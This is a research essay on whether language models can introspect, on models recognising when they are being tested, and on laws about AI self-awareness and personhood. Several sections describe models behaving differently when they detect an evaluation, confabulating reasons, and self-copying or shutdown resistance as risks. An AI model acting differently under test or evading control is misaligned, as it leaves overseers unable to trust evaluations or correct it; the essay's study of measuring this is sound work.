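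A language model could have a real advantage at predicting its own answers without having a self-model. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that the model might answer the hypothetical question in the ordinary way and report the result. A person can predict what they would answer to "17 times 6" by working it out, without knowing how they do arithmetic or how often they get it wrong.

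### Inserting a concept

Both of these tests concern lasting facts about a model. Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether models can report something about their internal state at a particular moment, which he arranged himself. The experiment, first published in 2025, works as follows:

1. He records the model's activations just before it answers "Tell me about bread" and subtracts the average for other words. The difference, v, is a vector that represents bread.
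2. He tells the model that a researcher may insert a thought into its processing, and asks whether it notices one.
3. While the model processes the question and answers, he changes the activations h in one layer to h + αv, where α sets the strength.
4. He counts a success only if the model gives a coherent answer, reports an inserted thought before mentioning the word, and identifies the concept correctly.

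The order in the last step matters because a model that has already started writing about bread could detect this from its own text, as an outsider could.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in the test, succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. It never reported an insertion in 100 trials without one. In many of the failed trials it denied noticing anything, although the concept sometimes appeared in its words. After "ocean" was inserted, one denial continued, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger insertions made the model talk about the concept without recognising anything odd, or produce garbled text.

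Lindsey tested whether an insertion just makes the model more likely to say "yes". He asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answers "no", and the insertions did not increase the number of "yes" answers. He also tested whether the model claims to notice a thought so that it can talk about bread. When he told it to talk about any concept it liked if it noticed nothing, the detection rate was still 18 per cent. The explanation in step 2 did affect detection. When he asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the insertion.

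Another of his experiments tested the model without asking it to look inward. He forced it to answer a question with an irrelevant word, such as "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident. If he had inserted the concept of bread before the forced answer, the model was more likely to accept the word as its own and make up a reason for it. Inserting the concept afterwards had no such effect. The model thus seems to check what it said against an earlier internal state, which is better evidence of self-monitoring in ordinary use. However, the reasons it gave were false, because Lindsey had chosen the word.

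### Later experiments and their false alarms

Two studies from early 2026 repeated the insertion test on models whose weights anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used models including Google's Gemma 3 27B. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) used a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues inserted concepts into an earlier part of the conversation and asked about them later. The studies scored answers differently, so the rates in the table are not directly comparable.

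| Model and condition | Reports an insertion | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Lindsey) | About 20%, with the right concept | 0 in 100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, as released | 10.8% | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B, tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 3 27B, before training as an assistant | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Qwen 32B, ordinary prompt | 0.3% | Very few |
| Qwen 32B, after reading a case for AI introspection | 39.9% | 0.6 points more |

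A detection rate is uninformative without a false-alarm rate. The version of Gemma in the fourth row, for example, reported an inserted thought in about 40 per cent of trials whether or not there was one.

The ability appeared only after further training. In OLMo, a model whose developers publish its intermediate versions, it emerged when they trained the model to prefer the better of two responses. Earlier training to imitate good responses had not been enough. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also suggests that models learn to deny having thoughts, and that this hides some of what they can detect. When the researchers removed the direction in Gemma's activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8 to 63.8 per cent. The rate at which Gemma also named the right concept rose from 4.6 to 24.1 per cent.

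Pearson-Vogel and colleagues also found that a model can hold information that contradicts its answers. Even when the Qwen model's answer was that nothing had been inserted, they found signs of detection in its middle layers, which faded towards the end of its processing. To check that the model was not just responding to noise, they measured how much information its answers gave about which of nine concepts they had inserted. This rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits when they first gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. Perfect identification would give log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, so the answers carried some information about the concept but were far from reliable.

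### Noticing a disturbance or noticing a thought

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* traces part of how detection works. Some features in Gemma respond to many kinds of disturbance and suppress later features that would otherwise produce the answer "no". Largely separate parts of the model identify the concept.

Singh and colleagues tested whether models report an insertion only when there is one. They added trials in which they left the activations alone and instead wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 3 32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's pattern when they only had to tell an insertion from nothing, often classified these prompts as insertions. The question partly explains this mistake, because an instruction to be obsessed with bread does change a model's activations, and neither available answer described what had happened.

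Singh and colleagues then offered "manipulation through the text" as a third answer, which makes the test fairer. Llama performed near chance and chose "insertion" too often. Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B also passed the two-answer test but failed the three-answer one. The models' reports may therefore reflect a general sensitivity to anything irregular. The researchers could not test Claude in this way because only Anthropic can alter its activations. They don't claim that the models they tested are incapable of introspection.

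They also argue that success with three answers would not settle whether a model introspects. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever an internal number exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on its internal state, but the program would not represent that state as its own. To distinguish this from introspection in a stronger sense, researchers would need to find a separate representation of the model's other representations. Lindsey acknowledges that he did not demonstrate one directly. On current evidence, the insertion test better supports self-monitoring than self-modelling.

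### What a model could have learned from text

The objection that a model may only be imitating its training text applies most clearly to the minimal-self questions, because their right answers are the same for nearly every language model and appear in many documents.

A better test covers something that did not exist when people wrote the training text. The habits that Betley and colleagues fine-tuned into models meet this condition, although a model could still guess "risk-seeking" from two or three obvious possibilities. Plunkett and colleagues (2025) made guessing much harder. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to make choices using randomly generated weights for different attributes, as a buyer might care three times as much about a flat's light as about its size. The model could then report the weights fairly accurately without seeing its own choices. It could not have learned these weights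 from internet text written before the researchers generated them. But it may have stored this information during fine-tuning, so the result does not show that it observes its own decisions as it makes them.

Concept insertion also answers the objection for the present state, because the researcher can choose a new concept for each trial. But it does so only for what the researcher can check, which is whether a concept was inserted and which one. Claude Opus 4.1 also described inserted thoughts as overly intense or as a gentle intrusion. Lindsey warns that such details may be embellishments, and a model could have learned them from human writing about inner life.

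A related problem is that a model may find the answer in the prompt. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) showed models sentences with labels based on the models' own activations, and the models learned to predict the labels for new sentences. Singh and colleagues found that a simple classifier could also predict the labels using only the initial encoding of the words, before the model had processed them. When they chose labels that no longer matched the sentences' meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always guessing the more common label.

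*Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's "self-assessed capability" can be read from its activations, but the same doubt applies. The researchers produced two states by telling the model either that it was a mathematical expert or that it was a small model that often makes mistakes. A classifier that separates these states may only be detecting which description the model has just read. Pushing one model's activations towards the "expert" state did raise its accuracy on school mathematics problems from 25 to 44 per cent, so the state affects the model's work. But it need not be an assessment of the model's real ability, which was the same in both states.

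### What an assessor could write

A pass in the insertion test would support a statement such as "this version of the model, with these instructions, correctly reported an inserted concept in 20 of 100 trials and gave no false alarms in another 100". A company could include this statement in its evidence on self-reasoning under the EU's Code of Practice. The result would not show that the model is self-aware, or even that it can report its internal states, since the model failed in 80 of the 100 trials with an inserted concept.

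The assessor should fix the layer and strength of the insertion before the trials begin. Lindsey's 20 per cent is the rate at the best setting he found, which suits a study of whether the ability exists but exaggerates how often it works. Finding no false alarms in 100 trials also doesn't show that the true rate is zero, since a model with a true rate of 3 per cent would produce none about 5 per cent of the time (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

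Suppose the model denies noticing anything in the 80 failed trials and in all 100 trials without an insertion. A "yes" from this model is then good evidence of an insertion, but a "no" is very weak evidence against one, because 80 of its 180 denials, or 44 per cent, are wrong.

A "yes" can also be nearly worthless when disturbances are rare. The version of Gemma that detected 63.8 per cent of insertions gave false alarms in 7.3 per cent of other trials. If its activations were disturbed on 100 of 10,000 occasions, it would give about 64 correct alarms and 723 false ones, so an assessor could not use the model to monitor its own faults in service.

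None of these scores measures how much a model can do unaided. Li and colleagues compared their results with a ranking based on users' preferences between chatbots and with a set of difficult science questions, neither of which measures autonomous capability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B had almost the same user ranking but very different awareness scores. In the benchmark's planning task, the model chooses from multiple-choice answers and does not carry out the plan. The two models that did best in Lindsey's tests were also the most capable he tested, but among the others he found no strong link between capability and detection. To find out whether self-knowledge accompanies autonomous capability, researchers could give the knowledge-boundary questions to models with known METR time horizons, preferably reporting separate figures for questions the models got right and wrong.

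Passing such a test would not establish that a model has conscious experience. According to higher-order theories, a system is conscious of a state only if it also represents that state, so evidence of such a representation would be relevant, though perhaps not sufficient. Under theories that tie consciousness to biology, the same evidence could be irrelevant. Lindsey advises against drawing strong conclusions about consciousness from his results. Li and colleagues treat awareness as a practical stand-in for consciousness because it is widely considered a prerequisite. But a system could have awareness without being conscious, and they recommend telling the public that today's models are not conscious.

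## Models that recognise a test

Most tests of a language model assume that it behaves in the test as it would with real users. This assumption can fail if the model can tell the two apart. In 2015, US regulators exposed a similar problem in Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected the pattern of a laboratory emissions test and ran the full pollution controls only then. The laboratory's readings were accurate but did not describe the cars on the road. A language model could learn through training to behave differently in tests, even if nobody intended it.

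Suppose a model refuses 98 per cent of harmful requests in a safety test. It recognises 80 per cent of them as test items and refuses all of those, but it refuses only 90 per cent of the ones it takes for real. If it mistakes 5 per cent of real harmful requests for tests after release, it will refuse about 90.5 per cent of them and comply with about 9.5 per cent, compared with 2 per cent in the test.

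Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) note in *EvalDetectBench* that a model might also behave worse in a test than in real use, because it detects that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

The test in this example is misleading only because the model behaves differently when it recognises the test. A model's internal activity may differ between test prompts and ordinary ones even if its output never mentions being tested, and its output may mention being tested even if it otherwise behaves the same. Researchers need separate evidence for the internal difference, the statement and the change in behaviour.

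### Asking the model

Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 transcripts of tests and real use from 61 sources and asked leading models to identify which came from tests. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues report that the best result was an AUROC of 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates two groups. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For example, suppose three test transcripts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two real ones score 0.6 and 0.2. The test transcript scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one test and one real transcript, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

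People did better than the models, with an upper figure of about 0.92 according to *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026). But the comparison depends on which transcripts are used. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar et al., 2026) used only ordinary chats from the collection and gives a human baseline of 0.819.

Researchers at LASR Labs and the UK AI Security Institute developed EvalDetectBench, which uses 746 newer transcripts. The 12 models they tested had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and the newest model did best in each of three commercial families. The researchers treat these scores as an upper limit on unprompted recognition, because a model that cannot recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they did not test.

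They also found that the result depends on the questions and conversations used. Using the same questions for every model lowered some scores by up to 0.08. Every model rated the real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the least test-like, so an assessor could make a model look better or worse at recognising tests just by changing which company's conversations represent real use.

### Reading the activations with a probe

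Researchers can also look for an internal difference without asking the model anything. A linear probe is a simple formula that turns a model's activations into a score. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built theirs as follows:

1. They took 16 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether the wording suggested a real user or an evaluator.
2. They averaged the activations in one layer for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result, v, is a direction in the space of activations.
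3. For a new prompt with activations a, the score is a · v, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the products. The score shows which group the prompt resembles more.
4. They calculated the AUROC for separating benchmark questions from real conversations.

In all six models tested, which had between 7 and 49 billion parameters, a probe on the best layer separated the two sets of prompts with an AUROC above 0.7. The activations therefore differ between the two sets, but this need not mean that the models represent the idea of a test. Benchmark questions often have lettered answers or a fixed layout, and the probe may be detecting those features.

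Devbunova separated a prompt's format from its purpose in an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. She trained one probe in the usual way, on benchmark questions and real conversations, and another on four kinds of prompt, including real requests rewritten as benchmark questions. The table gives the share of each kind that the probes classified as tests.

| Prompts | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
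|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Real requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Real requests as users wrote them | 0% | 0% |

The usual probe was detecting layout. Rewriting real requests in a formal academic tone, without changing their structure, hardly affected its output. The other probe looks much better, but all its conversational test material came from one collection, so it may have learned to recognise that collection.

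Heidari and colleagues partly meet this objection, because the prompts in each of their pairs matched in style and length. However, the benchmarks and conversations they then tested the probe on differed in topic, style and length.

Format also affects how models answer when asked whether a prompt is a test. When Nayan and colleagues used prompts that separate format from purpose, the best of the open models they tested reached an AUROC of only 0.622, and Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. In another experiment, rewriting the prompts reduced the accuracy of Gemma's answers from 57.5 to 33.8 per cent, yet a probe still separated test prompts from the others almost perfectly. The model may hold information that its answers do not use, or the probe may have detected the subject matter, which the rewrites did not change.

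### Whether recognition grows with size

If recognition grew predictably with a model's size, assessors could forecast it. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, claim that it does. They applied probes to open models with between 0.27 and 70 billion parameters and reported a power law, which has the form

d = c × N^k

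where N is the number of parameters, d is the distance of the AUROC from 0.5, and c and k are constants.

The evidence does not fully support the claim. The paper counts 15 models from four families but names only ten from those families, and it gives no value for k. One family has a single named model and two others have two each, which is too few to establish a trend within a family. The researchers excluded the Qwen models, whose scores did not rise with size, citing reports that they had been trained on benchmark data. Gemma 3 27B, the largest Gemma model, did not fit the pattern either.

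The measure is also doubtful. A probe with an AUROC of 0.3, which usually gets the order wrong, counts the same as one with 0.7. Each model's result comes from its best layer, and larger models generally have more layers to choose from. A power law cannot hold indefinitely, because d cannot exceed 0.5. If d doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 with ten times as many parameters, two more tenfold increases would take it to 0.8.

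Other studies find that size matters less than training. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models and found that the AUROC of the models' answers rose by only about 0.07 with each tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model to follow instructions raised it by 0.05 to 0.17. A model with one billion parameters had the highest probe score in their main comparison.

Li, Bai and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a model had been told that its answer would be scored. Among Qwen models, the probes' accuracy rose with model size, from 71 per cent at 0.6 billion parameters to 100 per cent at 30 billion. But accuracy was also 71 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters.

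A model's size may affect which clues it uses to recognise a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked small open models to explain their classifications. For models with fewer than five billion parameters, over 90 per cent of the reasons were about format or artificial-looking details. For models with 12 to 14 billion, the share was about 60 per cent, and the models more often considered the purpose of the question or recalled a benchmark. The reasons the models gave may not be what determined their answers.

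### Statements and behaviour

Heidari and colleagues also counted how often models mention a test without being asked. They gave each of their six models 1,000 prompts from an honesty benchmark, collected three answers to each, and had another model score the answers from 0 (no sign of awareness) to 3 (adapting strategically to the test). For every model, at least 93.9 per cent of answers scored 0 and at most 0.2 per cent scored 2 or more.

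The probe's score hardly predicted which answers would mention a test. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, and a random direction did at least as well for four of the six models. But when the researchers pushed activations towards the "evaluator" side, the average score for statements about being tested rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points in the four models where they tried this. The direction can therefore influence what a model says about being tested, but the experiment did not measure whether it changes how the model does the task.

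Experiments that measure behaviour are hard to interpret. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) altered internal units associated with statements about testing in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model. The model almost stopped making these statements and refused fewer harmful requests. It may have been refusing because it believed it was being tested, but the result alone does not establish this.

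However, refusals also fell in answers that contained no such statement, and the loss of the statements explained only 4 to 10 per cent of the fall. Many of the units also contribute directly to refusal. When the researchers preserved that contribution, about half of the lost refusals returned, but the statements did not. An unspoken belief might explain some of the rest, but the experiment does not establish this.

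A simpler method is to change the prompt's description of the situation. Nayan and colleagues gave 35 models 200 harmful requests, and the models complied with 18.0 per cent of them on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer reduced compliance to 13.2 per cent, and telling them that the situation was real reduced it to 12.2 per cent. Since both statements reduced compliance, any indication that the answer mattered may have made the models more cautious.

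Individual models varied widely, and only 21 of 140 comparisons between a model's answers with and without a framing were statistically significant. Two other findings, both reported in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), also suggest that large effects are uncommon. Sheshadri and colleagues found a "compliance gap" above 1 per cent in only five of 25 models, and Knecht and colleagues found that statements about being tested have limited effect on behaviour. An assessor can't infer that a model's results are wrong just because it recognises a test, and has to measure how much recognising the test changes that model's results.

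### A self-model or a classifier of prompts

An ability to recognise tests does not by itself show that a model represents anything about itself. Volkswagen's software could detect a test from a few readings, such as the position of the steering wheel, without needing to represent the car as being tested. A language model might sort prompts by their appearance in much the same way that a spam filter sorts email. The EU's Code of Practice nonetheless lists the ability to know whether a test is under way as a form of "self-reasoning".

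Some results fit the simpler explanation. In one part of the EvalDetectBench study, six models rated their own and one another's real conversations on a scale from 0 (real) to 1 (a test). The average rating was 0.498 for conversations from a model's own family and 0.521 for those from other families. Private information about their own habits should have given the models a larger advantage.

Li, Bai and colleagues found that the direction for "this answer will be scored" was nearly unrelated to the direction for the model's own ability. A model might therefore represent that it is being tested without using any estimate of its ability. But here too, the probes may only have detected what the prompts stated.

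A better experiment would use the same prompt for two systems with different jobs. Researchers could train two copies of a model on documents about two assistants, one that books hospital appointments and one that gives pupils exam practice. The copies would differ only in which assistant each had learned it was. Both would then receive the same multiple-choice biology question, in a prompt that did not mention their roles.

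A classifier that uses only the prompt would give the same result in both copies, because the text is identical. If the hospital copy treats the question as a probable test and the school copy treats it as routine work, each must be combining the text with stored information about its own job. The researchers should also ask each copy how the other should treat the question. If the school copy answers that the question would be odd at a hospital, its training has not simply made exam questions seem ordinary everywhere.

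A positive result would be evidence that the system has a self-model, though only of its role. The model's test scores would be no more reliable after a negative result, because a model needs only a classifier that recognises tests to behave differently in them.

### What system cards report

The Code of Practice requires a provider's evaluations to have internal and external validity. A result is internally valid if it is true of the test itself and does not come from a fault in the method, and externally valid if it is a good guide to behaviour outside the test. The 98 per cent refusal rate in the earlier example could be internally valid, since another laboratory might repeat the test and get the same figure, but it would be a poor guide to the model's behaviour in deployment.

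Developers now report on test recognition in system cards, which describe a model's testing. According to Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training.

A low rate is harder to interpret, because a model's unprompted mentions of a test give only a lower bound on how often it recognises one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic system card that reports a UK AI Security Institute comparison of two models. When asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 per cent of test situations and Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 per cent. Yet the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0 per cent to 2.3 per cent, which on its own would suggest that the newer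 model recognised fewer tests.

An outside evaluator declined to give a leading model an alignment assessment, which judges whether a model tends to act against its developers' or users' intentions. According to Heidari and colleagues, the evaluator declined because the model so often mentioned being tested that the results would be unreliable. They cite page 118 of a 2026 Anthropic system card, but their reference list contains two such cards, so the citation does not identify the model.

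Declining seems reasonable when the rate of such statements is high, since an assessment might have given customers unjustified confidence. But evaluators should not go ahead just because the rate is low. On the Institute's figures, Claude Opus 4.6 would look easier to assess than the other model if judged by its unprompted statements, but harder if judged by its answers when asked. A developer could also train a model to make fewer of these statements without making it any less able to recognise a test.

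### Remedies and their limits

Assessors can make tests look more like real use. Singh and Chaudhary rewrote 200 prompts that small models strongly classified as tests, removing telltale wording and layout. This changed the classification in about 48 per cent of cases, and in about 70 per cent when the researchers also adjusted the models' activations. The largest model had about 14 billion parameters, and the researchers expect rewriting to work less well on much larger ones.

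The experiment measured only how the models classified the prompts, so it does not show that the models then behaved as they would with real users. An assessor must also check that a rewritten prompt still tests the same thing. Some situations are hard to make realistic. To test whether an agent would damage a company's records, for instance, the assessor needs records that look valuable but can be damaged without harm to the company.

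Testers can avoid inventing situations by using deployment records for comparison. Williams and colleagues (2025) proposed removing the last answer from a real conversation and having the new model write a replacement. This works before release, when the new model has no deployment records. But Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that the original model's family still affected how much the conversation seemed like a test, even after they had replaced its last nine messages. They recommend using conversations from the new model's own family where possible.

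Records of real use are also inefficient for finding rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one of every 100,000 conversations, an assessor needs about 300,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Real use includes informal tests too, because some users try to get a model to break its rules.

Internal measurements would be more direct if they worked for individual prompts. To test this, Donnelly and colleagues trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to add an arbitrary mark to its answer when it took a prompt for a test. They tried to predict the mark from the activations using ten probes and two other kinds of method, all built from the original model. None consistently did better than chance.

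The mark is an imperfect label. It appeared in 99.7 per cent of answers to one exam-style benchmark, but in only 5 per cent of answers to a set of harmful requests and 14.8 per cent of answers in ordinary conversations. The trained model seems to have responded mainly to questions that looked like exam questions. Even so, this should have been an easy case for the internal methods, because the clues were obvious. Most outside assessors would also need the developer's permission to examine a commercial model's activations.

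Feng, Minegishi and colleagues found that adjusting a model's activations so that it behaves as if it were in ordinary use may also weaken refusal directly. A model that complied with a harmful request after the adjustment might have refused it in deployment, and the test would then overstate the danger.

Given these limits, assessors do best to publish safety results together with any evidence that the model recognised the test, as Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues recommend. Nayan and colleagues advise using pairs of prompts that make the same request in test-like and ordinary form, and reporting the direction and size of any difference. They also recommend a control with harmless prompts, where the difference should be close to zero.

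An assessor might report that a model refused 98 per cent of harmful requests in test form and 91 per cent of the matching requests in ordinary form. The assessor might also report that, when asked afterwards, the model identified 45 per cent of the test-form requests and 10 per cent of the ordinary-form requests as tests. The 91 per cent would be the better estimate of the refusal rate in deployment, but it may still be too high because the model took some of the ordinary-form requests for tests as well.

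## Laws and policy papers that name self-awareness

A draft resolution of the European Parliament, a Chinese safety framework and a bill before the Ohio legislature use the term "self-aware" or "self-awareness". The European draft treats self-awareness as a condition that robots might one day meet, and the Chinese framework treats it as a danger to prepare for. The Ohio bill treats it as a trait that no AI system has, regardless of what researchers find. The EU's Code of Practice instead uses "self-reasoning" for abilities that a provider can at least try to test.

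### A clause the European Parliament removed

Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, from his 1940s science fiction, forbid a robot to harm people and require it to obey them and protect itself. *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2016), a draft report for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee, treated these laws as addressed to the designers, producers and operators of robots "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware".

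The draft does not define "self-aware", so it is unclear whether robots had already met the condition. If the word means self-monitoring, any robot that checks its own battery is self-aware. If it means self-modelling, the four-legged robot that worked out its own shape had qualified ten years earlier. If it means conscious experience, there is no agreed test for it. The draft's stated reason for the clause is that Asimov's laws cannot be converted into machine code, but self-awareness would not obviously solve that problem, since a robot that can detect that one of its legs is short is no closer to having a usable definition of "harm".

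The full European Parliament adopted the resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, on 16 February 2017 without the clause. The resolution still addresses Asimov's laws to the people who make and operate robots, but adds "including robots assigned with built-in autonomy and self-learning". The new wording refers to two engineering properties instead of a mental one, and it drops the hint that the laws might one day apply to the robots themselves.

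Both versions define a robot's autonomy as its ability to make decisions and carry them out without outside control or influence. They add that this autonomy is purely technological and that its degree depends on how sophisticated the designers made the robot's interaction with its environment. This addition introduces something closer to context-awareness. The fenced airport shuttle runs without anyone controlling it but hardly interacts with its surroundings, so it could count as either very or barely autonomous under this definition.

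Parliament also reversed part of the draft's approach to responsibility. Delvaux proposed that the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, the lower other parties' responsibility should be. In the adopted text, greater autonomy increases the responsibility of whoever trained the robot, and responsibility must lie with a human "at least at the present stage". For example, under the draft, a hospital that had trained a care robot for a year could have cited the robot's autonomy to reduce its own responsibility, although the length of the training would have increased it. Under the resolution, the robot's autonomy and the length of the training both increase the hospital's responsibility.

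### Electronic persons

The resolution became famous for asking the European Commission to consider the implications of creating a legal status for robots "in the long run", under which at least the most sophisticated autonomous ones could be "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause. This was the last of several options Parliament listed for compensating people harmed by robots; others included compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. Delvaux's draft had gone further and given electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (2017) regretted that most coverage of the committee's vote had focused on personhood and neglected the proposed code of ethics for roboticists.

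Electronic personality depends on autonomy rather than self-awareness, and the resolution sets no threshold for "most sophisticated". A chatbot would probably not qualify, even if it wrote fluently about itself, because Parliament lists at least a minor physical support among the characteristics of a smart robot.

Parliament considered the idea because the traditional rules might not identify anyone who has to pay for harm caused by a robot's autonomous decisions. The victim could instead claim from a registered electronic person with its own fund. Companies are already legal persons for similar reasons, although nobody thinks they have experiences.

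More than 150 experts in robotics, AI, law and ethics rejected the proposal in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They argued that it overestimated even the most advanced robots and that liability could be proved without it. They also found no legal model that fitted. In their view, a robot with the status of a natural person would acquire human rights, and a company can be a legal person only because people represent and direct it.

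Electronic personality could also have left victims with less money. Another option in Delvaux's draft would have capped claims for property damage at the amount in the robot's fund. If a delivery robot with €50,000 in its fund destroyed stock worth €80,000, the shopkeeper would lose €30,000 that the manufacturer might have been able to pay. The cap did not apply to injuries and did not require electronic personality, but the two options together would have suited manufacturers. The adopted resolution still lists limited liability for makers and owners who contribute to a fund.

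EUbusiness explained before the vote that the Commission could refuse to propose a law but would have to give reasons. The Commission never proposed electronic personality, and in October 2020 Parliament itself declared that AI systems did not need legal personality.

### A forecast in China's safety framework

TC260, the national committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* in 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the framework classed self-awareness beyond human control as an extreme example of a "derivative risk", meaning an indirect effect of AI on society or the environment. The same class includes job losses, data centres' electricity use and students' loss of creativity.

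The committee released version 2.0 of the framework on 15 September 2025. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as a standards roadmap that shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. Two months later, China Daily (2025) reported the framework's warning that AI self-awareness cannot be ruled out in the future, and that systems might then try to break free of human control.

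A warning that something "cannot be ruled out" is almost impossible to refute, because it would remain just as reasonable if every system failed every test of self-awareness this year. This matters less in a forecast than in a rule, since nobody is fined or loses a permit because of a forecast. The measures that accompany the forecast determine what developers are supposed to do. Science and Technology Daily's *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* (2025) mentions different approaches for different levels of risk and a mechanism for updating countermeasures. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* also reports detailed technical recommendations for each stage of a system's life cycle. A developer can follow all of these measures without deciding whether its system is self-aware.

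That is fortunate, because self-awareness and loss of control can occur separately. An agent might copy itself to a second server only to finish a task sooner, representing nothing about itself except where its files are. The four-legged robot had a good model of its body but no way to escape human control. The concern in the framework has some basis, because a self-model could help a system resist being switched off. But an evaluator would learn more by checking whether the system resists shutdown or copies itself than by asking whether it is self-aware.

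### American laws on who counts as a person

Several American states have passed or considered laws to prevent AI from becoming a legal person. LexBlog (2026), which tracks state bills, lists these measures as a separate category. Most concern legal status, not what AI systems experience or know.

| State | What the measure provides about AI | Claim about sentience | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
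| Idaho | Nobody may grant it personhood | None | Law since July 2022 |
| Utah | No government body may recognise it as a legal person | None | Law since 2024 |
| North Dakota | Much the same | None | Law |
| Tennessee | It is not a "person" in the state's code | None | Law since April 2026 |
| Ohio | It cannot be a person, spouse, company officer or owner of property | All AI systems are "nonsentient" | In a House committee |

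Orrick's *U.S. AI Law Tracker* lists no penalty for Idaho's law, which makes sense for a rule about what the state may recognise. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* groups Idaho's law with those of Utah and North Dakota. Idaho and Utah also deny personhood to animals. Few legislators would deny that a dog can feel pain, so denying personhood under these laws does not imply a lack of sentience.

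The original version of Tennessee's bill excluded AI from "life" and "natural person" as well as "person". It defined life partly by the capacity for growth and reproduction, according to LegiList's *SB 837*. In April 2026 the Senate replaced this with one sentence, which excludes artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, hardware and "any type of machine" from the definition of "person". FastDemocracy's *HB 849* records the result as Public Chapter 781. A court applying the shorter text only has to decide whether something is software or a machine, which is usually obvious without a theory of life or a test.

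The sponsors' main argument is about blame. Cody Maynard, who proposed a similar bill in Oklahoma in January 2026, wants to stop companies from shifting responsibility for accidents onto their AI. He gives the example of a company that blames the technology for a self-driving car's crash, according to Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026). He says AI should have no more rights than a hammer. Tennessee's sponsors cited robots that companies had appointed as chief executives and chatbots that people had tried to run for public office, according to Tennessee House GOP's *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026).

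These laws rule out the arrangement that the European Parliament wanted the Commission to consider, in which a robot itself could owe compensation. They help crash victims less than Maynard suggests. A rule that the car is not a person removes one possible defendant, but it does not determine whether the manufacturer, the software company or the owner must pay. A state needs liability rules to settle that, and the Ohio bill has some.

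### Ohio's declaration

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, which Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced in September 2025, makes the owner or user who directed or employed an AI system responsible for any harm it causes. Developers and manufacturers may be liable if a defect caused the harm. Any attempt to hold the AI itself liable is void, and a company cannot escape liability just by labelling its system "aligned" or "ethically trained". Owners must supervise any system that could affect people's welfare, property or safety.

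The bill also declares AI systems to be "nonsentient entities for all purposes under the laws of this state" and forbids considering them to possess "consciousness, self-awareness, or similar traits of living beings". It defines none of these traits. It does define "emergent properties" as unanticipated behaviours that arise from a system's complex internal algorithms, but Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, points out that the bill never uses the term elsewhere.

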